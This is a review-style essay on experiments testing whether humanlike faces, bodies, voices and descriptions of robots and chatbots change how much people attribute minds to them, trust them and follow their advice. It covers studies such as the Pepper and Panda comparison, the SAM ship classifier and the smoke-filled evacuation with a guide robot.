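### Two robots that didn't speak

These participants saw no avatar or body that could have weakened the effect of the description. In *Feeling with a robot*, Schömbs, Klein and Roesler (2023) compared the effects of a robot's description and its body, and the body had the clearer effect. Online, 180 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A robot on video showed them each of the 63 moves. Half saw Pepper, a humanoid with a head, arms and hands, and the rest saw Panda, an industrial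 robot arm.

Before the task, half of each group read a story about "Charlie", who was friendly, liked helping people and had enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends. The other half read a technical description of the robot's cameras, movement and efficiency. The story had no significant effect on how humanlike people found the robot, but Pepper's body had one, and not only on questions about appearance. On a set of questions that included how humanlike the robot's capabilities were, Pepper averaged 32.3 and Panda 26.0, although both demonstrated exactly the same moves.

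Schömbs and colleagues suggest that the robot's appearance overshadowed the description. This is plausible, since people read one paragraph and then watched the robot make dozens of movements. Participants still remembered the description afterwards and used it. When offered a petition for a new sensor, one person who had worked with the industrial arm explained that Charlie was cool and should be able to play more games with his friends. People can evidently enjoy a story about a robot, and even act on it, without rating the robot as more humanlike.

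The robot's body and its description differed less in their effects on empathy. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 4, participants reported 0.18 points more empathy for Pepper than for Panda, and 0.20 points more with the story about Charlie than with the technical description, but neither difference was significant. Neither the body nor the description significantly changed how many people signed the petition or left the robot a message in a guestbook. People's tendency to anthropomorphise technology predicted empathy better, explaining about a tenth of the variation. The experiment therefore counts against the fourth view on perceived human-likeness, but not on sympathy for the robot.

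It also leaves out most of what the fourth view is about. The videos had no sound, and the robots neither wrote nor spoke, so the only words in the experiment were the researchers'. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents most consistently when the agents produce language and respond to what people do. Pepper and Panda did neither, so the experiment shows that a body can outweigh a paragraph of description but did not test whether it can outweigh a conversation.

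The two experiments on description are easy to reconcile if people rely on what they have heard mainly when they have little other information. The companion video influenced people who were judging language models in general, but its effect on cognitive ratings shrank once they saw Theta's answers. The story about Charlie made little difference to people who could watch the robot. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* fits the same pattern, since the effects of its robot descriptions did not recur when people met the robot in person. A description may matter more if it changes who people think is acting, as when Crowell's students heard that a hidden person was controlling the robot.

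### Why a profile picture is a weak test

Whether words or pictures have the larger effect depends on which words and pictures the researchers chose. Reani and colleagues compared a thoroughly rewritten conversation with a small, still photograph and found that the conversation had a slightly larger effect. Schömbs and colleagues compared one paragraph with a whole humanoid body and found that the body had a larger effect. These results don't contradict each other, because each team found the larger effect for the side it had made stronger.

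A still photograph beside a chat lacks most of what makes a face informative. It doesn't look at the user, and its expression is the same after good news and bad. Kawabe's cube seemed more alive when its eyes faced the direction it was moving, but the eyes in a profile picture don't move. The user has to read the text to take part in the conversation, but may not look at the photograph again after the first message.

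People also know from email and social media that anyone can put any picture beside a name, so they may treat a bank's photograph of "David" as decoration rather than as a picture of whoever is writing. An animated face whose lips form the words is much harder to separate from the speaker, and so is a robot in the room.

Broadbent's healthcare robot had both of these features, and its face did raise ratings of agency and experience. We can't compare the size of that effect with the effect of David's photograph, because each of Broadbent's participants met every version of the robot and the two studies used different questionnaires. The robot's blood-pressure script also gave people very little evidence of a mind, so the face would have had more influence on their ratings. A moving face might raise ratings much less after an hour of good conversation with a current language model, but none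 of these experiments tested that combination.

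## Whether ratings, reactions and real encounters give the same answer

Experiments support each of the four views, partly because researchers have measured several different responses and called them all mind attribution. Some asked people to rate a picture, some timed them as they sorted words, and some let them describe in their own words what they had seen. A face could change one of these responses without changing the others.

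Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and traced some of their conflicting findings to the kind of evidence each study used, such as questionnaires, behaviour or brain activity. The questionnaires also differ from study to study, and the field has no standard one. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for valid and reliable questionnaires for humanoid robots, and only 11 papers qualified.

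### Rating a capacity and granting a mind

A person can think that a robot senses, remembers and plans, but still say no when asked whether it has a mind. Koban and Banks (2024), in *It feels, therefore it is*, compared these two kinds of answer by reanalysing six studies with 967 participants. In each study, people watched or met Ray, a humanoid robot controlled by a hidden person. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Ray had each of 20 mental capacities, then answered a yes-or-no question about whether it had "a mind".

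In the largest study, 410 Americans rated Ray's capacities to feel at 3.50 on average, slightly below the midpoint of 4. Yet 56% said that Ray had a mind, so the study could be cited for or against the first view, depending on the measure.

Ratings of feeling predicted the yes-or-no answer best. Across the six studies, each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76. So if half of the people who rated feeling at 3 said yes, about 64% of otherwise similar people who rated it at 4 would. An extra point for basic abilities such as moving independently multiplied the odds by only 1.40, and ratings of social and moral abilities did not reliably predict the answer. Koban and Banks suggest that people already expect a robot to sense and act, so these abilities don't affect their answers much.

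If the same is true of chatbots, a cleverer one could score higher on agency without persuading many more people that it has a mind, while one that seemed to have feelings might persuade them. But people gave both kinds of answer at the end, and some may have decided that Ray had a mind and then raised their ratings of its feelings to match. All six studies used the same robot, and Koban and Banks warn against assuming that the results apply to AI without a body.

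People who say yes when asked whether an AI has a mind can mean different things. Datteri (2025) discusses the idea that people can attribute a belief to a robot with or without thinking the robot really has it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that someone who says "ChatGPT is conscious" could have. A survey respondent might say it because it seems expected, a member of a fan forum might say it out of loyalty, and a companion-app user might be playing along as they would with a cartoon character. Others sincerely believe it. Only some of these people would act on the claim outside the survey or the game, for example by planning around the chatbot's feelings.

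Social pressure may also lower ratings. Giebeler's *In the Face of Uncertainty* raises the possibility that people hold back from saying that a robot can feel because it seems socially unacceptable. A realistic face might make it easier to say either that a robot can feel or that it can't, so a change in ratings doesn't prove that beliefs have changed.

### Reaction times and brain scans

Implicit measures are meant to avoid this problem by recording responses that people don't deliberately choose. The most common measure is how quickly people pair two ideas, as in the second experiment on robots with and without eyes.

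In *Mind Perception at Play*, Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of measure in a live setting. A screen turned transparent for six seconds while a human actor or the humanoid robot Pepper waved, jogged or did another action behind it. The 160 participants then used a mouse to choose whether the action went with high or low agency, or with high or low experience.

Participants chose "high agency" about as often for the robot as for the human, but they took longer to decide about the robot. A questionnaire would have recorded the same result for both, but not the delay. The delay could mean that people doubted the robot's agency, or only that robots were less familiar. People who hesitate also tend to curve the mouse towards the answer they don't choose, but the amount of curve did not differ significantly between the robot and the human.

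Brain scans don't settle the matter either, because they can differ from what people report. *Pay Them No Mind* (Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel, 2021) describes two examples. In one experiment, people reported as much empathy for a mistreated robot as for a mistreated human, but a brain area associated with empathy and distress responded more to the human. In the other, people played a game against a human and two robots. Activity in brain areas used for thinking about other minds was very similar for all three opponents, but people rated the human and the humanoid robot as more intelligent than the mechanical-looking one.

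*Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* concludes that results from implicit measures so far "do not tell a coherent story". These measures are useful for checking whether people give a rating only out of politeness. But a quick reaction does not necessarily show what someone believes, since a person can flinch at a film monster without believing it is real.

What people do can differ from both their ratings and their reactions. In experiments, Keijsers and colleagues told some participants that a robot could think and feel. Being told this affected how acceptable participants found abuse of the robot, but it did not make them less likely to humiliate it when they had the chance. Trust ratings can also differ from how much people rely on a system.

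### What people say to an AI

Researchers can also collect evidence from conversations without suggesting to users that a chatbot might have a mind. This is an advantage because people in the ten-country study of GPT-4o readily called the chatbot conscious when asked but almost never raised the subject themselves.

Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, describe earlier tools for this kind of analysis. The Mind Perception Dictionary counts words about minds, and AnthroScore estimates how far a sentence treats something nonhuman as human. Neither tool identifies whose mind the speaker means. If a user writes "I'm worried" and the assistant replies "I understand", a count of mental words includes both "worried" and "understand", although the user has said nothing about the assistant's mind.

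Yan and colleagues labelled each message by who attributes a mind to whom. They count a user as treating the assistant as having a mind if the user asks "What do you think?" or confides something, as in "I haven't told anyone this". This is a low threshold, because someone can ask a chatbot what it thinks out of habit.

The researchers tried the method on more than 20,000 conversations in which language models played both the user and the assistant. About 34% of the simulated users' messages attributed a mind to the assistant. Describing the user as anxious about closeness and abandonment raised this figure by 13 percentage points on average, but only about half of the effect remained when they left out requests for the assistant's opinion. Instructing the assistant to flatter and agree with the user made it attribute a mind to itself 15 percentage points more often, but hardly changed how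 often the user attributed a mind to it.

This is weak support for the idea that users' needs matter more than the system's manner, because no people took part. The share of messages attributing a mind to the assistant ranged from 18% to 53% depending on which model played the user. Yan and colleagues also cite a study that ran the same comparison with simulated and real users and found that the AI's characteristics mattered much more to the real users.

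The labelling method is more useful at this stage than the percentages. Researchers could apply it to real conversations in which some people see an orb and others see a face, but everyone talks to the same model. The method would still miss people who attribute a mind to the assistant but never mention it.

### Meeting the robot

*A Robot by Any Other Frame*, by Sebastian Wallkötter and colleagues, shows that results from pictures and videos can change when people meet the robot itself. However, the researchers varied the robot's description and behaviour and kept its looks the same.

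In the first experiment, 77 people saw a picture of Nao online with one of two descriptions. Both gave the same facts, but one was worded to suggest more of a mind. In the second, 62 people watched videos of Nao playing the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The sociable version said "we", gestured, looked back and forth between the player and the game, and said it really enjoyed playing. The unsociable version looked only at the game and told the player they were the 27th person to play.

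In the third experiment, 99 students at Uppsala University read one of the descriptions and then played the game with either the sociable or the unsociable Nao. They all rated the robot's mental capacities from 1 to 5.

| What varied | Setting | Less mind suggested | More mind suggested | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Online picture | 2.14 | 2.79 | 0.65 |
| Description | In person | 2.31 | 2.50 | 0.19 |
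| Behaviour | Online video | 1.79 | 2.39 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour | In person | 2.31 | 2.50 | 0.19 |

Both differences were significant and fairly large online, but neither was significant in person. Description and behaviour may still matter when people meet a robot, because both in-person differences were in the expected direction. By a rough calculation, their margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could be zero or as much as half a point. Wallkötter and colleagues also tested directly whether the effects were smaller in person than online, and the results were not significant (p = 0.069 for description and 0.107 for behaviour).

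They suggest that each cue counts for less in a real encounter because people have so many others to go on. The averages for behaviour fit this. The sociable robot scored about the same in person as on video, while the unsociable one scored half a point higher in person, as if being in the room with it partly made up for its unsociable behaviour.

Other differences could also explain the results. The online participants, recruited from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, only watched and spent about five minutes on the task, while the students played the game themselves and spent about 25 minutes. The video result also comes from an attentive minority, because 170 of the 232 people who completed that survey failed an attention check.

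Earlier research on physical presence is mixed too. Wallkötter and colleagues cite studies in which robots in the room drew more empathy and engagement than robots on a screen, and others that contradict them. In *Embodiment Matters in Social HRI Research* (2023), Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch examined how humanlike design affects both people's ratings and more objective outcomes. Koban and Banks cite the paper among work showing that having a body meaningfully affects how people perceive and evaluate an agent. Findings about depicted robots may therefore not hold for robots that are physically present.

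The problem is less serious for chatbot avatars, which exist only on a screen. Someone looking at an animated face on a phone is already seeing the product, whereas someone looking at a photograph of the robot Nao has to imagine meeting it. Online experiments on avatars mainly lack a real conversation and enough time for the novelty to wear off.

### Comparing designs and choosing pictures

Studies can also disagree because of how researchers show designs to people. When each person sees every version, as in Broadbent's and Kalegina's studies, differences between generous and harsh raters cancel out, but people also pay more attention to whatever changes. Keijsers and colleagues suggest that comparison may have affected an earlier experiment in which people judged whether several robots and a human had minds. Participants may have used the human as the standard, so that no robot seemed to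 have much of a mind, whereas someone who uses only one AI app makes no such comparison.

Showing each person a single design avoids this but lets people judge by different standards. A person who sees only a smart speaker may rate how humanlike it is for a gadget, while someone who sees a woman's photograph may compare the system with a woman. The speaker could then score higher even if nobody thought it had more of a mind. This may partly explain why the pictured device scored higher than the photograph in the counselling experiment, and why the speaker scored higher than the robot in the travel-assistant videos. Supporters of the third view treat such results as evidence that expectations change what people see in a system, but expectations may only change how people use the scale.

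Many experiments also use only one picture for each design. Suppose three photographs would score 3.9, 3.2 and 2.8 for how much the system seems to feel, and three orbs would score 3.4, 2.9 and 2.4. On average, the photographs lead by 0.4 points. A researcher who chooses the highest-scoring photograph and the lowest-scoring orb will report that the photograph leads by 1.5, but one who chooses the lowest-scoring photograph and the highest-scoring orb will report that the orb leads by 0.6. The orb scores higher in three of the nine possible pairings. Recruiting ten thousand participants would not fix this, because it would only make the estimates for the same two pictures more precise.

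A single photograph also shows a person of a particular sex, age and attractiveness, at a particular picture quality. The counselling and investment experiments each used only one photograph, so neither can separate the effect of a human face from the effect of that particular face. Gender may be especially hard to separate from humanness, since *Humanness as social normativity* links judgements of how human a face seems to people's ideas about men and women. The experiment on robots' eyes used 48 pictures, so this problem affects it much less.

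### The best evidence about everyday use

Someone who uses an AI app every day sees one design, talks to it for a purpose and rarely fills in a questionnaire. The most relevant experiment would randomly assign each person one interface from a set of several faces and several orbs, all using the same model. It would last for weeks, and the researchers would record what people said and did as well as how they rated the system.

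Of the experiments on perceived mind described so far, those with the counselling and investment chatbots come closest to real encounters, because each participant used one design and had some kind of conversation with it. Although they used single photographs, these experiments deserve more weight than the morphing surveys as evidence about chatbots. But each chat was short, and neither experiment reported a separate rating of how much the chatbot seemed to feel.

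Ratings of pictures are better evidence about first impressions, which matter when someone is choosing an app or opening it for the first time. For robots, live encounters should count for more than pictures. Reaction times and brain scans can help explain results from ratings or live encounters, but they are too inconsistent to be the only basis for choosing between an orb and a face.

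## Whether a humanlike appearance raises trust and reliance

People who warn about humanlike AI usually assume that a human face leads users to see a mind in the system, that seeing a mind leads them to trust it, and that trust leads them to follow it even when it is wrong. Most of the experiments on faces tested only the first step. The other two steps need separate evidence, because a user can believe that a chatbot has feelings and still check its tax advice.

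Even if a humanlike appearance increases attributed mind, which increases trust, which in turn increases reliance, the effect of appearance on reliance may be small. Suppose a photographic face raises attributed mind by half a standard deviation compared with an orb, each standard deviation of attributed mind adds half a standard deviation of trust, and each standard deviation of trust adds half a standard deviation of reliance. The face would then raise reliance by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or an eighth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 2,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting that effect, far more than most experiments in this field recruit.

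A face could also raise trust without changing how much of a mind people think the AI has, for example by making a medical app look more professional. That makes the overall effect of appearance on reliance worth testing, as well as the links from appearance to perceived mind and from perceived mind to trust.

### Pooled results for robots and screens

The best general evidence for humanlike design comes from studies of robots. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch, 2021) pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Overall, humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on people's responses to robots. By convention, a medium effect is a difference of about half a standard deviation between two groups' averages, so the average person in the humanlike group would respond more favourably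 than about 69% of the people in the other group.

The effect is sizeable, but the humanlike features included movement and communication as well as looks, and most of the studies measured how people perceived the robot rather than what they did with it. The overall result is therefore poor evidence that a face makes people rely on a machine. Roesler and colleagues found no benefit for task performance.

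The effects are smaller for screens. *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism* (Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen, 2007) reviewed 46 studies that compared interfaces with and without a humanlike figure, and pooled 25 of them statistically. Adding a face explained about 2.5% of the variation in results (a d of roughly 0.3). Questionnaire answers changed more than behaviour did.

Making the face more realistic had even less effect. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reports that in Yee's analysis greater realism explained about 1% of the variation in ratings and made no difference to behaviour. Yee's team also worried that participants were partly giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

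The pooled studies date from 1996 to 2005, when animated faces were crude, so a convincing modern face might have a larger effect. A bigger problem is that the analysis used "behaviour" to mean outcomes such as task performance and memory. A face can help someone remember a lesson without making them more willing to follow bad advice.

More recent research has not filled this gap. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 24 measured trust only by asking people about it, two used only behaviour, and seven combined ratings with another measure.

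Five of the 33 studies concerned anthropomorphism, and their results were mixed. In one, people trusted a humanlike chatbot more when it was warm than when it was competent, and the reverse was true for a machinelike one. This fits the view that a system's look and behaviour should match. In two healthcare studies, people preferred text to a speaking or embodied system and thought it more reliable. Those two studies averaged 18 participants and shared four authors, so they are only weak evidence.

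### Realistic and cartoon science presenters

Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025), in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, found that a realistic face earned more trust than a cartoon, the opposite of what they had expected. They showed each of 491 people in Germany one version of a one-minute AI-generated video about using gene therapy to treat colour blindness. The script was always the same, but the presenter was either a woman or a man and looked either fairly realistic or like a cartoon. Participants rated the presenter from 1 to 5.

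| Rating | Cartoon woman | Realistic woman | Cartoon man | Realistic man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.44 | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.88 |
| Integrity | 3.50 | 3.81 | 3.77 | 3.83 |
| Benevolence | 3.41 | 3.78 | 3.57 | 3.81 |

Realism had a small but statistically significant positive effect on all three ratings. After adjustment for age, trust in science and other differences between viewers, it explained about 1% of the remaining variation in ratings of expertise, 3% in integrity and 4% in benevolence. This order fits the evidence on mind attribution, because benevolence, or having good intentions, is closer to warmth than to ability, and a more human face seems to affect perceived feeling more than perceived competence.

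The table also shows that realism raised the woman's expertise rating by 0.39 points but lowered the man's by 0.03, and that nearly all of the gain in integrity came from the woman. Baake and colleagues used only one video for each version, so an unconvincing animation of the cartoon woman could account for much of both gains. They acknowledge that the videos may have differed in attractiveness or in how smoothly the faces moved. The gain in benevolence is more secure because it appeared for both presenters.

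The "realistic" presenters scored only 2.90 out of 5 for realism, against 2.07 for the cartoons, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a nearly perfect face. The researchers also avoided labelling the presenters as AI-generated before viewers rated them, and viewers didn't have to act on what they had learned about gene therapy.

### A medical chatbot on eighteen screens

Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*. They asked 80 students in Shenzhen to imagine consulting a medical chatbot and showed them still pictures of its screen. The chatbot had a photograph of a real woman's face, a cartoon woman or an abstract icon. Its replies either acknowledged the patient's worry or kept to the medical facts. Each combination had three versions, and every student rated all 18 screens.

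Students trusted the photograph most, the cartoon less and the icon least. Sympathetic wording also raised trust, slightly more so when the picture was more human. Appearance explained 90% of the variation in trust, as measured by partial eta squared. In the experiment with science presenters, the same measure was at most about 4% for realism.

Much of this gap could come from how the two teams collected their ratings. Suppose three people rate an icon at 2, 4 and 6 for trust and a photograph at 3, 5 and 7, so that each person gives the photograph one point more. An analysis of repeated ratings removes differences in how generous each person is overall, so the picture explains 100% of the remaining variation. If six different people had given the same six ratings, the picture would explain only about 9% of the variation, because most of it would come from differences between generous and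 harsh raters.

Ouyang and colleagues also averaged each student's ratings over several similar screens, which removed more of the random variation. The 90% therefore mainly measures how consistently the students favoured one kind of picture over another, not how much of people's trust in a medical chatbot depends on its appearance.

However, repeated ratings can't explain the consistency. If students had disagreed about which picture deserved more trust, the figure would have been low no matter how many screens they saw. They evidently shared a preference, and because each design had three versions, it is unlikely that one attractive photograph produced it.

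It is less clear what the preference means, because someone who sees 18 screens that differ only in picture and wording can easily guess what the researchers are comparing. In a pilot study, 30 other people rated how human each chatbot looked, and a calculation from the published statistics suggests that appearance explained about 80% of the variation in their ratings. The trust ratings in the main experiment followed the pictures at least as closely, as one would expect if students were partly judging which screen looked best. However, the two sets of ratings are not strictly comparable.

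The eye-tracking results may matter more for overtrust than the ratings do. After adjustment for the size of each area, students looked at the photograph about three times as long as at the icon. They spent about 15% longer on the chatbot's text when it had the icon rather than the photograph. In interviews, some students said that with a less human picture they turned to the text to judge whether the information was sufficient and credible.

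A human face might therefore draw attention away from the advice a patient should check. But people also look longer at text they find hard to understand, and the researchers didn't test whether the extra reading helped anyone notice a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues warn against equating trust ratings with actual reliance.

### A ship classifier that was wrong half the time

Carter, Loft and Visser tested reliance by giving people advice that was often wrong. They recruited 98 Australian students and analysed data from 93. Each student looked at 96 ships through a simulated periscope and had to identify each one's type and heading. A system called SAM suggested an answer, which the student could accept or replace. SAM was right about every ship in clear conditions, half of those in haze and none of those in fog.

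For some students, SAM appeared as a realistic humanoid robot, which a separate group had picked from ten images as the most competent and trustworthy-looking. Others saw a camera lens like that of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. SAM's voice was either monotone, rose and fell at random, or changed in tone to signal confidence. In this last, informative version, the voice fell when the answer was right and rose, as in a question, on whichever part was wrong.

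The table shows three results for each look and each voice. Discrimination measures how well students told good advice from bad. A student who accepted right and wrong answers equally often would score zero.

| Version of SAM | Trust rating | Discrimination | Confidence in accepted advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 4.93 | 3.06 | 5.36 |
| Camera lens | 4.93 | 2.87 | 5.17 |
| Monotone voice | 4.55 | 2.06 | 4.99 |
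| Random inflection | 4.90 | 2.16 | 4.97 |
| Informative inflection | 5.39 | 4.54 | 5.79 |

The humanoid robot had no detectable advantage over the lens in trust ratings, discrimination, or confidence. For trust ratings and discrimination, the data were about four times as likely if appearance made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence of no effect. The result for confidence was inconclusive.

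Voice made a large difference only when it carried information. Students found random inflection more humanlike than the monotone, but it hardly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that human features help people use a machine well only if those features help them predict its errors. Students also gave the highest trust ratings to the version of SAM that sounded unsure when it was wrong, so admitting uncertainty doesn't seem to have reduced their trust.

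The large advantage of the informative voice is less surprising given how the study was set up. The researchers told that group what the two tones meant and made them practise telling them apart. SAM's tone also matched its accuracy perfectly, so it effectively marked each wrong answer, which a red light could have done as well. Real AI systems do not always detect their own errors, so their signals of doubt would be less helpful.

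The null result for looks is tentative. With 93 people, the margin of error for the difference in trust is about 0.4 standard deviations either way, by a rough calculation, so the study could easily have missed an effect of the size that Yee and colleagues found for adding a face. Both versions of SAM also had a man's name and a human voice, so even the lens version had human features.

The students did not rate the humanoid robot as more humanlike than the lens, probably because each saw only one picture and had nothing to compare it with. When Carter and colleagues showed both pictures to 17 other people, that group rated the robot much higher. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether seeing more human-likeness raises trust, but a fairly realistic test of what happens when a company chooses one picture over another.

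Finally, the researchers had told everyone that SAM worked well in clear conditions and badly in fog. Students could decide whether to trust it by looking at the weather, which made its appearance less important. Someone who doesn't know when a chatbot is likely to fail might rely more on its appearance.

Other experiments that Carter and colleagues review mostly agree with theirs. In an investment game with six levels of facial realism, people preferred the more realistic faces but didn't entrust more money to them. Studies of a bomb-disposal robot, a drone that searched for potholes and an industrial robot found no effect of humanlike features on people's behaviour. In two other studies, one on classifying images and one using a computer game, people said they put more trust in a system with a human face or avatar, but they behaved no differently whether they saw the avatar or the human.

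By contrast, one study found that young participants trusted and relied on a medical phone app more when it had a photograph of a young female doctor than when it had no photograph. Older participants did not. The photograph suggests medical training as well as humanity, so the young participants may have taken it as a sign of expertise.

### Longer conversations but no more money

Few experiments on trust have been large enough to rule out even small effects. The main exception is the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, which had 2,400 participants in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. As in the first study, participants knew they were chatting with an AI system and discussed everyday subjects such as food.

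The researchers gave the more humanlike chatbot a person emoji and a name such as Alex, and had it write informally and vary its response speed. The other design had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral and consistent replies. Separately, they made the chatbot either warm and curious about the user or factual and focused on the task.

They then measured trust with a trust game played for money, in which each participant decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. In the usual version of this game, the entrusted points multiply and the recipient decides how many to return. People who had met the most humanlike chatbot entrusted almost exactly as much as those who had met the least humanlike one (d = 0.002). The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more.

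People did notice the humanlike design. They rated the most humanlike chatbot 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale and sent it more messages (d = 0.25), but they did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that human-likeness increases trust only when people also think the system is capable and shares their goals.

The average could hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, a more humanlike design raised self-reported trust, and in Japan one version lowered it. These comparisons had only about 100 people per version in each country and covered several outcomes, so some differences would probably have appeared by chance.

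The study provides limited evidence about faces, because the only visual difference was an emoji. The trust game also measures whether people expect the chatbot to be generous, rather than whether they expect its answers to be correct. A person might expect nothing from a chatbot in a money game and still follow its advice about a rash. But people clearly noticed the bundle of human features, and it had no effect on the amount they staked, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human-likeness raises trust automatically.

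The longer conversations may matter more than the lack of an effect on trust. A design can keep people talking without making the system seem more reliable, and this could contribute to dependence.

### From an apparent mind to following advice

A driving-simulator experiment in *The Mind in the Machine*, by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, supports the link between attributing a mind to a machine and trusting it. Participants used an ordinary car, an autonomous car that could steer and control its own speed, or the same autonomous car with a name, a gender and a voice. Comparing the two autonomous cars separates the effect of the human features from that of automation.

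According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*, people with the humanlike car reported more trust in it and had a more relaxed heart rate during a simulated accident. They also blamed the car less, which is a little surprising because people usually think a being with more agency deserves more punishment for causing harm. But the collision was unavoidable, and people may give a driver they consider competent the benefit of the doubt.

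The car in this experiment had no face, although the experiment is often cited as evidence about humanlike appearance. Waytz explained in Slate (2014) that the car's name, voice and gender increased trust. These features also seem to have made the car appear more intelligent, and people have obvious reasons to trust an intelligent driver. It is less clear whether they would trust a car more because it seemed to have feelings. A calm heart rate is better evidence of trust than a questionnaire alone, but it doesn't show that someone would leave the car in control when taking over would be safer.

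Colombatto and colleagues distinguished between attributing intelligence to ChatGPT and attributing feelings to it. The 410 Americans who rated ChatGPT's mental capacities in 2024 also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each question, they saw an answer that the researchers said came from ChatGPT, and they could then change their own. To control the accuracy of this advice, the researchers actually used answers from people who had taken the questions earlier.

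When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, by roughly three or four percentage points for every ten points on the 100-point scale. Those who attributed more capacity for experience to it switched slightly less often. The researchers suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be biased or unpredictable, at least on matters of fact.

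People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of it in the task (−0.10). Researchers who had only the survey answers could have wrongly concluded that seeing consciousness in an AI system made people depend more on its advice in this task.

People's ratings of how much they trusted ChatGPT on the population questions correlated fairly strongly (0.58) with how often they switched. But they gave these ratings after the task and may have based them partly on what they remembered doing.

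Following the advice in this experiment was not overtrust. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before they saw the advice, which was itself right 62.5% of the time. When the two disagreed, each must therefore have been right about equally often, so switching to the advice did not affect accuracy on average. Final accuracy was 63.1%. Participants also had good reason to expect the real ChatGPT to know more about national populations than they did.

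The experiment also doesn't show that attributed intelligence causes people to take advice, because the researchers didn't vary how intelligent ChatGPT seemed. Someone who has found ChatGPT useful for years will probably both rate it as intelligent and follow its advice. Chen and colleagues came closer to a causal test. Their companion video raised ratings of mental capacities but didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the model. However, the model's poor answers may have outweighed any expectations the video created.

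Population figures are also an unemotional subject. Colombatto and colleagues point out that apparent feelings could matter more when someone wants advice about a relationship or their mental health. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner, for example, may prefer an adviser who seems to understand heartbreak. Students who talked to the AI counsellor Cure trusted it more when its picture suited what it disclosed about itself, but that experiment did not measure whether they would follow its advice.

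One finding is that people who more often used AI companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice. They may have learned from experience that a charming chatbot can be wrong, or they may differ from other users in ways unrelated to the apps.

### Following a robot through smoke

People can also rely heavily on a machine that doesn't look human. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire with artificial smoke and a real alarm. They recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Each volunteer first followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room.

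For some volunteers, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. The researchers then filled the corridor with smoke. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, lit with red lights, pointing with its white "arms" to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left the way they had come in, which had exit signs.

Everyone in this test followed a robot that had already got lost, though Robinette had expected people to ignore it. People began to question the robot when it made obvious errors during the emergency, but some still followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot after it made mistakes, so experiments on a screen can underestimate how far people will rely on a machine under pressure.

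The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible explanations. The volunteers may have realised they were not in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Any of these would make the result less alarming, because the volunteers could have followed the robot without misjudging it.

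Robinette's experiment shows that people can follow an unreliable machine even when little in its looks suggests a human mind. The label on the robot's side, the lights and the urgency of the situation may have been enough. A text-only chatbot with "medical assistant" at the top of the page could gain trust in a similar way. Robinette's team did not compare the robot with a more humanlike one, so the experiment can't show whether a face would have increased reliance. Everyone followed the robot in the main test, so a face could hardly have raised the number there.

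### Where the chain breaks

When a humanlike appearance fails to raise trust, the reason seems to be the kind of mind it suggests. A face makes people more willing to say that a machine can feel, but has a less consistent effect on how capable they think it is. People follow an AI system's factual advice more when they think it is intelligent, but not when they think it has feelings. A photographic face could therefore make a chatbot seem more sympathetic without making users less sceptical of its answers.

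This explanation combines results from different experiments, and nobody has tested it in a single experiment. It fits the study in six countries, where people found the humanlike chatbot more human but not more competent, and didn't entrust more to it. It also explains why the picture of a doctor could be an exception, since a doctor's job suggests knowledge.

Stated trust and actual reliance are linked, but not strongly enough to treat them as the same. People who said they trusted ChatGPT's answers tended to accept them. But when researchers changed how humanlike a system looked, ratings changed more often than behaviour did. A designer who measures only ratings may conclude that a face has made people rely on the system's advice when it has only made the screen more appealing.

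Even an increase in reliance would not always be overtrust. Suppose a face leads users to accept 50 more answers out of every 1,000, whether the answers are right or wrong. On average, one of those 50 would be wrong if the system is right 98% of the time, and 25 would be wrong if it is right half the time, as SAM was. Of these experiments on appearance, only the one with SAM compared how people treated right and wrong advice, and it found no harm from the humanoid picture.

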